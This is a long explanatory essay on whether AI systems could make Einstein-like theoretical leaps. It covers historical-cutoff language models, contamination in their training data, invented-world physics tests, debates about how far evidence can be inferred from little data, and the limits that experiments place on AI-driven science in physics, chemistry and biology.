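Physicists in the late nineteenth century thought light was a wave in an invisible medium called the aether. If the Earth moved through the aether, light should have seemed faster in some directions than in others. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference in 1887 and didn't find it, so physicists faced the clear question of why no one could detect motion through the aether.

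The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had an answer by 1904. He found equations that convert the measurements of someone at rest in the aether into those of someone moving through it. For a person moving at speed *v* in direction *x*, the time becomes

*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) ÷ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. A clock that travels with this person is at *x* = *vt*, so the formula reduces to *t*′ = *t*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At 60% of the speed of light the square root is 0.8, so the clock shows 8 seconds when 10 have passed.

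Lorentz treated *t*′ as a mathematical aid and kept a single true time for the whole universe. Henri Poincaré called *t*′ "fictitious time", as Zahavy (2026) notes in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind. In 1905 Einstein argued that *t*′ was simply time. The two interpretations used the same equations, so no experiment could tell them apart, but Einstein's led to new questions. Asking whether a travelling twin ages less than one who stays at home makes sense only if *t*′ is time. In that case the traveller does age less, and every law of physics has to fit this new kind of time. Einstein went on to show that energy has mass, and in 1915 his general theory of relativity explained gravity as the curvature of space and time.

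The step was probably smaller than Einstein made it look. *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (2026), a historical study, points out that Einstein's 1905 paper has no references and leaves out a decade of work on the problem. In a 1940 account, Einstein praised Lorentz's work on electrons but didn't mention Lorentz's equations for time or Poincaré.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed giving an AI system everything people knew before 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes this as a test for artificial general intelligence.

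A 1911 cut-off makes the test easier than it sounds, because the system could read Einstein's 1907 insight that acceleration mimics gravity, which he soon published. The system would still have to connect gravity with curvature and find the right equations. A cut-off just before 1905 would be a better test of whether it could reinterpret time.

A more detailed version of the test, from May 2026, could use any major discovery:

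1. The developers submit the system's design and training method. A committee then chooses a discovery that the developers don't know about in advance.
2. The committee collects everything people knew before the discovery, and the system may learn from nothing else.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists faced at the time, without steering the system towards the answer.
4. The system can ask for experiments. A team supplies the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them.
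5. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The problem is hard to describe without giving away the answer. One suggestion, asking the system to explain time dilation (the slowing of moving clocks), would reveal Einstein's main conclusion, because nobody had observed the effect by 1905. Asking why nobody can detect the aether would be fairer.

The standard for passing is also too weak for special relativity. Lorentz's theory, with some corrections by Poincaré, is formally equivalent to Einstein's. A judge who compared only the equations would have to pass Lorentz, although Lorentz never took the step the test is meant to detect.

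### Models that learned from old books

Modern language models have been trained on thousands of explanations of relativity, so the test can't be used on them. Several groups have instead trained models only on old text.

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters, or weights. He trained it on 22 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and then on physics texts. He also used reinforcement learning to train it to explain why the nineteenth-century physics it knew couldn't account for experiments such as those on radioactive decay and on light knocking electrons out of metal. One version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, according to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, and a later version did better.

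Explaining why an old theory fails is only part of finding a new one, and the prompts had already identified the experiments that mattered. Later material also probably leaked into the training data. The version that scored 0.58 seems to descend from the standard 22-billion-token model, which "includes some post-1900 data" according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a cleaner version. Hla has also made a model with a 1905 cut-off, trained on about 40 billion tokens. *GPT-1905* describes its knowledge as including Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity, so it would be a natural candidate for repeating Einstein's step.

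*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, Talkie, trained on text up to the end of 1930. Its training text covers relativity, but it could try to reinvent something later, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. In one test, the researchers showed Talkie a few example programs in Python, a modern computer language, and asked for new ones. Its correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. Given a function that moved each letter five places forward in the alphabet, Talkie changed a plus sign to a minus to make one that moved the letters back. That suggests some understanding of what it means to undo an operation, but it is far from inventing a theory.

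The closest match to Hassabis's date is TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) introduced in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their main tests cover historical events and general reasoning, not relativity. They also tested the other models, with these results:

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
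|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 36.7% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM (1913) | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43.3% | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie (1930) | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 55.8% | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 4 billion | Modern text | 77.4% | 51.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

"Earlier" and "later" refer to each model's cut-off date. A model recalled an event if it gave correct information that wasn't in the question, even if it got the year wrong.

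### How later knowledge gets in

The last column of the table should be zero. Yet Talkie's answers included Franklin Roosevelt's presidency in 1936 and the division of Germany after the Second World War, and TypewriterLM's included the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this leak to library catalogues, which may date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began. The *Philosophical Magazine*, a leading physics journal, began in 1798, so a 1920 volume on relativity could be dated 1798 and leak in the same way.

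Leaks are probably more common than the last column suggests, because these models fail to recall most of their training data. TypewriterLM recalled 20.3% of the events before its cut-off. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its training data covers roughly 3% of events after the cut-off. One clear explanation of relativity in that data might be enough to spoil an Einstein test.

Using modern models to help build historical ones can also introduce modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues found that the best software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. They also used two Claude models to train Talkie to hold a conversation. To keep modern knowledge out, Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on answers written almost entirely with words from the historical passages they were based on.

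### What a small model's failure can show

The science questions in the table are at grade-school level, and guessing would get about 25% of them right. GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder ones. If it also fails to discover relativity, we can infer almost nothing from that about what a much more capable model would do.

These models are tiny by current standards. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which gives about 2 × 10²² operations for Talkie. GPT-3, from 2020, used about 15 times as many. Levine and colleagues think they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the ones that solved research problems in 2026.

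Better controls would make a failure more informative. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on text from the web, using the same design. Suppose a future historical model and its twin know the physics of the historical model's time equally well. If the twin can derive the slowing of clocks from Einstein's assumptions, but the historical model never thinks of those assumptions, that would be real evidence that the historical model lacks insight. If neither can follow the derivation, both are too weak. A success would be impressive even from a small model, as long as no later physics had leaked into its training data.

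The shortage of old text is a problem only because today's models need so many more words than people do. The language of the text also matters. Einstein read the important papers in German, but TypewriterLM and Talkie learned mainly from English and may have missed some of them.

### Hiding the names

Another approach is to disguise a historical choice between explanations and give it to a modern model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) reported such an experiment with a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The model saw two explanations of the same evidence and had to identify which one reinterpreted the evidence, so guessing would score 50%. Three of the five cases came from history, and the experimenters made up the other two. In the disguised versions, they replaced every name with a meaningless one, and in half of these they also removed the statistics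 on how well each explanation fitted.

| Case | Named | Disguised, with statistics | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| The two made-up cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

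*Null Controls* concludes that the model behaved as if it were remembering the answers instead of judging the explanations. It still chose correctly when relativity was disguised, probably because the expression √(1 − *v*²) is recognisable even with different letters. Excluding relativity, it chose correctly in only 17 of 48 disguised trials with statistics (35%).

The made-up cases fit this conclusion less well. The model can't have read about them, but it still did much better with the names. The names must have helped in some way besides recall, perhaps by showing what kind of quantity each symbol stood for. A physicist might also struggle to reinterpret time without knowing which symbol meant time, and the experiment included no people for comparison. The model was also much weaker than the best available in October, so the result is more a warning about how to design such tests than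 a measure of what AI can do.

Another experiment in the paper separated inventing an idea from recognising a good one. The researchers hid the term 0.4 sin 3*x* in artificial data and had a model suggest the missing term. It suggested sin π*x*, sin 2π*x* and sin 3.7*x*, but never sin 3*x*. When the researchers supplied sin 3*x*, their program easily distinguished it from the wrong terms.

### Physics in invented worlds

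Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on invented worlds, whose laws the models could not have memorized. Each model read 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, worked out rules to explain them, made the rules precise, used them to predict new situations, and then reviewed its own work. Each stage took place in a new session, so the model had only its earlier written answers to work from.

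In one world, force equals mass times *velocity*, whereas in ours it equals mass times acceleration. If you push a 2-kilogram box with a force of 10 units in that world, it moves at a steady speed of 5 and stops as soon as you stop pushing. Pushing for twice as long moves it twice as far. In our world, a box starting from rest would go four times as far without friction.

The models passed all the required stages in 6 of 15 runs in this world, 6 of 15 in a world that followed Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in "Decay World", which has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. There they nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often got the size wrong, because they slipped back into ordinary physics. In the box example, this would be like correctly saying the box goes further but answering "four times" instead of "twice". When a run contained an error, the model's review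 of its own work missed it at least two-thirds of the time.

The models may have done better on each stage than these pass rates suggest. A model with a 74% chance of passing each of three stages would pass all three only 40% of the time. The score of zero out of 15 also comes from a small sample, since a model with a true pass rate of 18% would fail all 15 runs about one time in twenty. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the hidden rules of most ARC-AGI-3 games, which suggests that newer models are better at learning unfamiliar rules. But a game shows the player what happens after every move, while Zhang's models had to build a theory from a fixed list of observations. Running his test on Astra would show whether the improvement extends to that kind of task.

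### Zahavy's missing jump

Zahavy argues that language models lack *abduction*, one of the three kinds of reasoning that science needs. Abduction means inventing a cause or rule to explain something surprising. The other two are *induction*, which infers a general rule from many cases, and *deduction*, which works out what follows from a rule. He thinks models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of abduction.

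Zahavy's example is general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost all the data, and astronomers explained the one known anomaly, a slight shift in Mercury's orbit, by imagining an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Deduction couldn't have produced general relativity either, because deduction needs premises. Einstein found his premise by imagining a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects fall as they do on Earth. Zahavy concludes that an AI would need a *world model*, a simulation of the physical world in which it could act and see what happens.

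He concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915, and that it might also notice that Maxwell's theory of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. But a contradiction between two successful theories is a kind of error to reduce. Data also played a larger part than his argument suggests. Einstein said that he gave up his draft theory in 1915 partly because it got Mercury's orbit wrong.

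Results since January also count against the claim that models can't perform abduction at all. Zahavy says ARC puzzles require an abductive leap because they give too few examples for induction and no instructions for deduction. By July, Claude Opus 5 was solving about 90% of the puzzles in ARC's second version. Zahavy could still argue that models lack Einstein's physical imagination, which he considers a separate part of the process.

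Physicists haven't always needed that kind of imagination, though. *Null Controls* examines eight concepts that particle physicists introduced and finds that mathematics came before experiments in four of them. For example, physicists proposed that quarks have a property called "colour" because a known particle would otherwise have broken a rule of quantum theory. Proving what a theory allows was one of the areas where AI improved most in 2026, so an AI might find new concepts through mathematics before it can imagine falling from a roof.

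### From laws back to predictions

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) think AI is developing in the opposite order to physics. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles, Kepler found formulas for the planets' orbits, and Newton and Einstein found principles that explain such formulas. Early AI programs searched data for formulas. More recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, make excellent predictions but don't produce a law that people can read.

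The trend depends on which systems you choose. Shalyt and colleagues themselves mention that language models have recently found formulas for particle collisions, so some newer work is moving back towards laws. They say that the reversal reflects what developers choose to build, and that some subjects may have no simple law to find. If protein folding is one of those subjects, AlphaFold's lack of a formula isn't a failure of insight.

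Their stronger claim is that AI has produced new solutions and new equations, but never a successful new principle or mathematical framework for physics. They don't attribute this to a lack of creativity, and one of their counterexamples is Anthropic's model Fable, which disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when certain algebraic transformations can be reversed. People found the construction it used hard to understand at first, but later explained it geometrically.

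They think models lack the judgement to choose an idea worth years of work. Scientists rarely write down how they make that choice, so a model has little to learn from. Training also rewards answers that experts already find plausible, but a revolutionary idea usually looks wrong to them at first.

The mathematical results since July mostly support this claim. OpenAI's October collection came from about 4,000 existing problems, so it shows a great ability to solve problems but not to choose them. The framework that the November proofs reportedly share may be an exception if other mathematicians find it useful, though it is mathematical and extends an older theory. No AI is yet known to have introduced a principle that changed how physicists describe the world.

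### What would count as passing

Suppose a system has learned only from text written before 1905, and the testers ask why nobody can detect motion through the aether. To pass, it should do four things:

- Explain the result without assuming that anyone is truly at rest, and derive Lorentz's equations from that new starting point.
- Draw a conclusion that goes beyond Lorentz, such as that the same rules of time apply to every force, or that energy has mass.
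- Choose its own best theory. If it writes 1,000 theories and a modern judge picks out relativity, the judge has supplied about 10 bits of hint, in Gowers's terms.
- Fail an exam on later experimental results that nobody could have worked out in advance. If it passes that exam, something has leaked.

One success might be luck, so the testers should use several discoveries. They should also include cases where the old theory was right, to catch a system that always proposes a new one. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers correctly attributed this to an unknown planet and found Neptune in 1846. The same explanation failed for Mercury's orbit, which required a new theory of gravity.

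Shalyt and colleagues also suggest testing AI in artificial worlds with simple hidden laws. If a system succeeds there and rediscovers relativity, but still finds no new theories of the real world, the problem may lie in physics itself, because the remaining theories might be too complicated to find or too hard to test.

An AI would show most convincingly that it can form a new theory by producing one that correctly predicts something nobody has observed. Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, but astronomers didn't measure the bending of starlight it predicted until 1919. A correct theory from an AI might take just as long to confirm.

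## What deeper insight could do in each science, and where experiments set the pace

A scientist with deeper insight should learn more from existing data and need fewer new experiments. Some people think a superintelligence could work out much of physics from a few moments of video, while others expect it to spend most of its time waiting for experimental results, as human scientists often do.

### Three frames of a falling apple

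Yudkowsky made the boldest claim in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story. He imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and the flickers add up to a grid of about 4.2 million bits. Another grid arrives every ten years, and in between, physicists work out the laws of the universe that the grids depict. They have to make a major correction after the third grid, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

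Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. A "Bayesian superintelligence" would give each hypothesis a probability and correctly update all of them after every observation. Yudkowsky says that one watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would have general relativity "under direct consideration". He says it might guess general relativity from the first frame if it could see a bent blade of grass.

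His reasoning starts from how much a single *bit* of evidence can do. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so each relevant bit halves the number of hypotheses that remain:

hypotheses left = hypotheses at the start ÷ 2ᵏ

With *k* bits of evidence, you can therefore single out one of 2ᵏ equally likely hypotheses. In another essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky considers 100 million hypotheses. Twenty bits leave about a hundred of them, and 27 are enough to find the right one.

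A webcam supplies bits very quickly. One uncompressed 640 × 480-pixel frame has about 7.4 million bits, so three frames have about 22 million. If general relativity fits into a kilobyte of computer code, as one participant in the later debate guessed, 8,000 bits would be enough to pick it out, and the three frames contain nearly 3,000 times that many.

But most of those bits may have nothing to do with gravity. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a bit gives no information about an unrelated quantity, and that a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version. So the dispute is mainly about how many of the 22 million bits are relevant.

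The formula also assumes that every hypothesis starts out equally likely. A mind with a good sense of which theories are natural needs less evidence, because it considers those theories more likely from the start. *Einstein's Arrogance* uses the arithmetic to defend Einstein, who said he would "feel sorry for the good Lord" if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted his theory. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to pick out the right equations from so many candidates, and probably had far more than an ideal reasoner would have needed to be confident in them.

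A commenter objected that Einstein may have been lucky, since most theorists who feel sure of a theory turn out to be wrong. Luck can replace a few bits of evidence. If 128 physicists each bet on a different theory, one of them can be right with seven fewer bits, because 2⁷ = 128. Replacing a hundred bits this way would take 2¹⁰⁰ physicists, or about 10³⁰.

### titotal's reply

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the claim in 2023. He took it to mean that the AI would consider these theories likely, not just write down their equations, since random typing could also produce those.

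He grants that the AI would learn a lot from the first frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the pattern in the middle of the red patch shifts more than the pattern near its edges, and parts of the pattern disappear on one side while new parts appear on the other. That is enough to suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could reveal acceleration. After that, each frame adds less, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing.

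He then asks what the AI could learn about gravity. Newton's theory says that any two masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. To an observer who doesn't know about the Earth, this looks like evidence against Newton. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, the force is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

where *G* is the gravitational constant. With nothing else acting on them, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, roughly the width of a dozen atoms. titotal's own figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, but correcting it doesn't rescue the AI, because a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in 1798, he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep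 out draughts. titotal says nobody does an experiment like that by accident.

The fall also has many other possible explanations. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull equally on everything, or the apple might have some unseen property like electric charge. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in it. The frames don't show how gravity changes with distance either, so the AI couldn't tell whether the force falls as 1/*r*² or 1/*r*³.

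Evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory would be even harder to find. Astronomers had to measure a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight by about one two-thousandth of a degree. For an apple near the Earth's surface, the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre in a one-metre fall. If a webcam frame shows a scene one metre tall, each pixel covers about two millimetres, roughly two million times that difference.

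titotal then reveals that the pictures he used to illustrate his essay, one of an apple and one of grass, are computer graphics. The software that made them contains neither theory of gravity, so an AI that deduced general relativity from them would have deduced too much.

### What titotal's readers answered

One reader questioned whether Newton's theory should be the default. The reader argued that discovering that gravity weakens as 1/*r*² would support Newton's and Einstein's theories equally, and that a mind that knew curved geometry as well as we know flat geometry might find Einstein's just as simple. titotal answered that Newton's takes fewer symbols to write and less code to simulate. The reader replied that a law can be simple and still hard to simulate. For example, programmers round off the positions of objects in simulations, but don't conclude that space comes in tiny steps.

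titotal then accepted that general relativity might be the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein did about light and electromagnetism. A system that had seen only three pictures would not know those things. The reader agreed that the three-frame claim might be an overstatement and did not defend it.

One of titotal's rival explanations, an accelerating spaceship, helps Yudkowsky's argument because it is essentially the accelerating box that led Einstein to general relativity. An AI that saw two different apples fall at the same rate would have one of Einstein's main clues, but it would still be far from his equations.

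Other readers thought the AI should study the light instead of the fall, because colours, shadows and reflections might lead it to the laws of electromagnetism and then to relativity. But an ordinary webcam records only three numbers for each pixel, and each number is the total light over a wide band of colours. titotal pointed out that nobody can reconstruct a detailed spectrum from three numbers.

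The most ambitious reply described a reasoner that considers every possible computer program and favours the shortest ones that reproduce its data. In this exchange, a reader guessed that general relativity would fit into a kilobyte. Another objected that the program would also have to describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which would take far more code than the laws of physics. The reasoner might then prefer strange laws that made the rest of the description shorter. The first reader thought the extra description might fit into a megabyte, but nobody calculated its size.

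No real machine could reason this way by brute force, because there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ different strings of 8,000 bits. A physical superintelligence would need some insight into which theories were worth considering. Yudkowsky may be right that an ideal reasoner would have general relativity among its candidate theories, but titotal's calculations show that three frames would give it very little reason to believe the theory.

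An earlier debate, *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, concerned a program by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell that had extracted laws from data. Given measurements of moving mechanical systems, it found quantities that stay constant, as energy does. A critic replied that Schmidt and Lipson had done most of the discovery themselves. They supplied positions and velocities instead of video, chose heavy parts so that air resistance hardly mattered, and told the program to look for constant quantities. He compared this to supplying 89 of the 90 bits needed to find a hypothesis, which leaves the machine to choose between two possibilities instead of 2⁹⁰. Yudkowsky agreed that the program did not support his claim about superintelligence and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

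### Faster thinking and slow experiments

A real superintelligence could ask for better data than three frames of video, but it might have to wait for that data. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism". In his 2017 essay, he argues that no mind could discover how cells age just by reading everything scientists have written and thinking about it. Somebody has to do the experiments, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years.

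Suppose a project needs *T* months of thinking at human speed and *m* experiments, one after another, that take *L* months each. If a machine thinks *k* times as fast as a person, then

project time = *T* ÷ *k* + *m* × *L*

Take a ten-year project with 108 months of thinking and twelve one-month experiments. The experiments make up 10% of the time.

| Researcher | Thinking | Experiments | Total | Overall speedup |
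|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 108 months | 12 months | 120 months | 1 |
| Thinks 10 times as fast | 10.8 | 12 | 22.8 | 5.3 |
| Thinks 100 times as fast | 1.1 | 12 | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| Thinks a million times as fast | Almost 0 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Thinks 100 times as fast, needs 3 experiments | 1.1 | 3 | 4.1 | 29 |
| Thinks a million times as fast, needs 3 experiments | Almost 0 | 3 | 3 | 40 |

Faster thinking can make this project at most ten times as fast. If experiments took up half the time, the limit would be twice as fast. Better insight can raise the limit by reducing the number of experiments. Faster thinking does this only if the machine uses the extra time to find a better plan.

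For example, suppose exactly one of 1,000 chemical compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a month. A laboratory that tests one compound at a time needs about 500 months on average. If it instead tests a mixture of half the compounds, the result rules out 500 of them. Repeating this with the remaining compounds finds the right one in ten months, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

An even better plan takes only one month. A lab could number the compounds, write each number as ten binary digits, and make ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The lab then tests all ten mixtures at once. The active compound's number has a 1 for each mixture that kills the bacterium and a 0 for each that doesn't.

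Real compounds may interfere with one another in a mixture, and more than one may work. Even without these complications, no experimenter can guarantee finding the right compound with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests. An instrument that took more detailed measurements could provide more than one bit per test, so inventing a better instrument may save more time than analysing the old results more cleverly.

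### Amodei's five limits

Amodei, who expects a country of AI geniuses to transform biology, also thinks experiments would hold it back. He compares extra intelligence to extra pilots, who are of little use to an air force that has run out of planes. His 2024 essay lists five things that could be in short supply or get in the way:

| Limit | One of Amodei's examples | What better insight might change |
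|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Fewer experiments, or tests on cells in place of animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Better instruments |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies pulling on one another can move chaotically | Very little, for detailed long-range forecasts |
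| Constraints from humans | Laws require clinical trials, and people resist changing their habits | Trials that need fewer patients or less time |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around the laws of physics. He predicts that AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means the country of geniuses.

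He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the rates are similar, because experiments and new equipment involve a delay that extra researchers can't shorten. Suppose every major discovery needs three rounds of experiments, each lasting a year. Even millions of geniuses would finish no major discoveries in the first year. In ten years they could complete three generations of discoveries, with teams working on a huge number at the same time in each generation.

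Some of his predictions go beyond speeding up current trends. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and that reductions of 95% or more seem possible. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100 years, and would take about 148 years to fall by 95%.

His suggestion that lifespans might double to about 150 years is more speculative. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died. He acknowledges that slowing ageing would require different treatments. He also points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, but nobody has shown that a drug can do anything similar in people.

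In late 2026 it is too early to test the forecast, because the 5 to 10 years have not clearly begun. Amodei thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026. Models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had not, which is part of his definition, but nobody has shown that any model is better than a Nobel winner in most fields and can also run a research programme alone for weeks.

The five limits have held up well so far. The most striking scientific results of 2026 came in mathematics, where no one has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. This isn't conclusive evidence for his explanation, because computers can also check many mathematical answers automatically, which makes it easier to train models in mathematics than in biology.

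### Theoretical physics: a formula for gluons

Theoretical physics is close to mathematics, and AI has already contributed a new formula to the field. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) calculated a *scattering amplitude* for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A scattering amplitude gives the probability of each possible outcome of a collision. Physicists usually find it by adding up Feynman diagrams, which represent the different ways the collision can happen. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles, but the terms often cancel to leave a very short answer.

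Each gluon has a plus or a minus *helicity*, depending on how its spin relates to its direction of motion. Physicists often assumed that if only one gluon has minus helicity, the amplitude is zero at *tree level*, where the diagrams contain no loops. The usual argument is a counting one:

1. Each of the *n* gluons has a polarisation vector, and every term in the amplitude must pair each of these vectors with another polarisation vector or with a momentum.
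2. You can normally describe the gluons in a way that makes every product of two polarisation vectors zero.
3. Every vector then needs a momentum to pair with, but a diagram supplies at most *n* − 2 momenta.
4. There aren't enough to go round, so every term is zero.

Guevara and colleagues show that step 2 fails when the gluons are in a "half-collinear" alignment. This alignment requires either a mathematical space with two dimensions of time or momenta that are complex numbers, so it doesn't occur in ordinary spacetime with real momenta.

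The physicists worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons. For four, the central part is

*A* = (*s*₂₃*s*₄₁ + *s*₁₂*s*₃₄) ÷ 2

where each *s* is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of two gluons. The answer is +1 or −1 if the two products agree and 0 if they differ. For six gluons the formula already has 32 terms.

GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for one important case, in which a gluon with minus helicity decays into *n* − 1 gluons with plus helicity. It found a pattern and guessed a formula for every *n*. The formula is a product of *n* − 2 factors, each 0 or 1, with a sign attached, so the answer is always +1, −1 or 0. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), the proof took 12 hours, and the group spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

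Finding the much simpler formula hidden in the long ones is a modest example of insight, but the model did not choose the problem. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) notes that the physicists decided where to look and drew on earlier work by Edward Witten and others. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might like to make the result look smaller, but the physics paper gives the same account. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a leading expert on amplitudes, hopes that such models will become a general tool for "simple formula pattern recognition", according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026).

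*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) uses the same approach to extend the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity. It may also help explain why a simplified version of the theory of gluons has complicated solutions even though its known tree diagrams looked almost trivial. Guevara and colleagues say they don't yet understand what role these amplitudes play in the full theory.

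No experiment can test the gluon formula directly, because no laboratory has two dimensions of time. The formula didn't need such a test, since it follows from a theory that physicists already accept, but a new theory of particles would need one. Even if a superintelligence proposed a hundred good theories in an afternoon, physicists would still need a particle accelerator to rule out ninety-nine of them. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva took about ten years to build. Deeper insight might help by finding a prediction that physicists could check with cheaper equipment or existing data.

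### Chemistry and materials: laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories remove some of the delays between experiments. In 2009, researchers at Aberystwyth and Cambridge described Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about which yeast genes produce certain enzymes and then tested them. It could start more than 1,000 experiments a day, but each could take up to five days. If each batch depended on the results of the last, Adam could complete only about 70 rounds of five-day experiments a year, however fast its computer was.

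A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory went further in 2023 with A-Lab, which makes solid materials. Software chooses a recipe partly by learning from published ones. Robots mix the powders and heat them in a furnace, and an X-ray machine examines the product. If the recipe fails, the software tries to improve it. The team reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

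Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues soon challenged that claim. They argued that the software had often misread the X-ray patterns, and that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were less neatly arranged. They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

The robots clearly did the mixing and heating, so the dispute is about whether anyone correctly identified the products. More experiments don't help much if a laboratory misidentifies what it makes. A system with a chemist's insight might have noticed that a familiar disordered compound explained the pattern better, and used a second instrument to check. Here, better thinking could make an existing laboratory more productive without speeding it up.

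Even a reliable automated laboratory can't speed up every reaction, and making a few grams of a substance is only the first step toward a useful material. To test whether a battery will last ten years, engineers can age it faster at high temperatures, but they need evidence that this resembles normal ageing. A superintelligence might find a better accelerated test, but people would still want to see some batteries survive ordinary use.

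### Biology: protein shapes and a disputed enzyme

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example of AI that can replace some slow experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which affects what it does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. DeepMind and its partners later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

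AlphaFold depended on decades of experiments. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured, and it works less well on proteins unlike those. Its standard predictions also show a protein in only one shape, although many proteins change shape as they work. Knowing the shape doesn't by itself tell a biologist what happens when a drug blocks the protein in a living person.

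Amodei calls AlphaFold a narrow tool, but considers it proof that AI can do much better than decades of careful human modelling. That seems fair for problems where biologists have collected a lot of consistent data. Most biological data are much messier. For example, a measurement of the proteins in a tissue sample may not show which type of cell they came from or what the cell was doing. Amodei therefore expects the largest gains from AI that designs experiments and invents new ways of measuring, not from AI that only analyses existing data.

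An example from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has done this. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that Anthropic had credited its model with part of a biological discovery. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

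Claude may have contributed little insight if the group's findings already contained the main idea, but a great deal if they contained only puzzling measurements that it then explained. Complete records of what the group shared and what Claude suggested would help settle this. Either way, the announcement followed four years of human research, so we can't tell from this discovery how quickly an AI could have made it from the beginning.

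### Medicine: waiting to see whether patients recover

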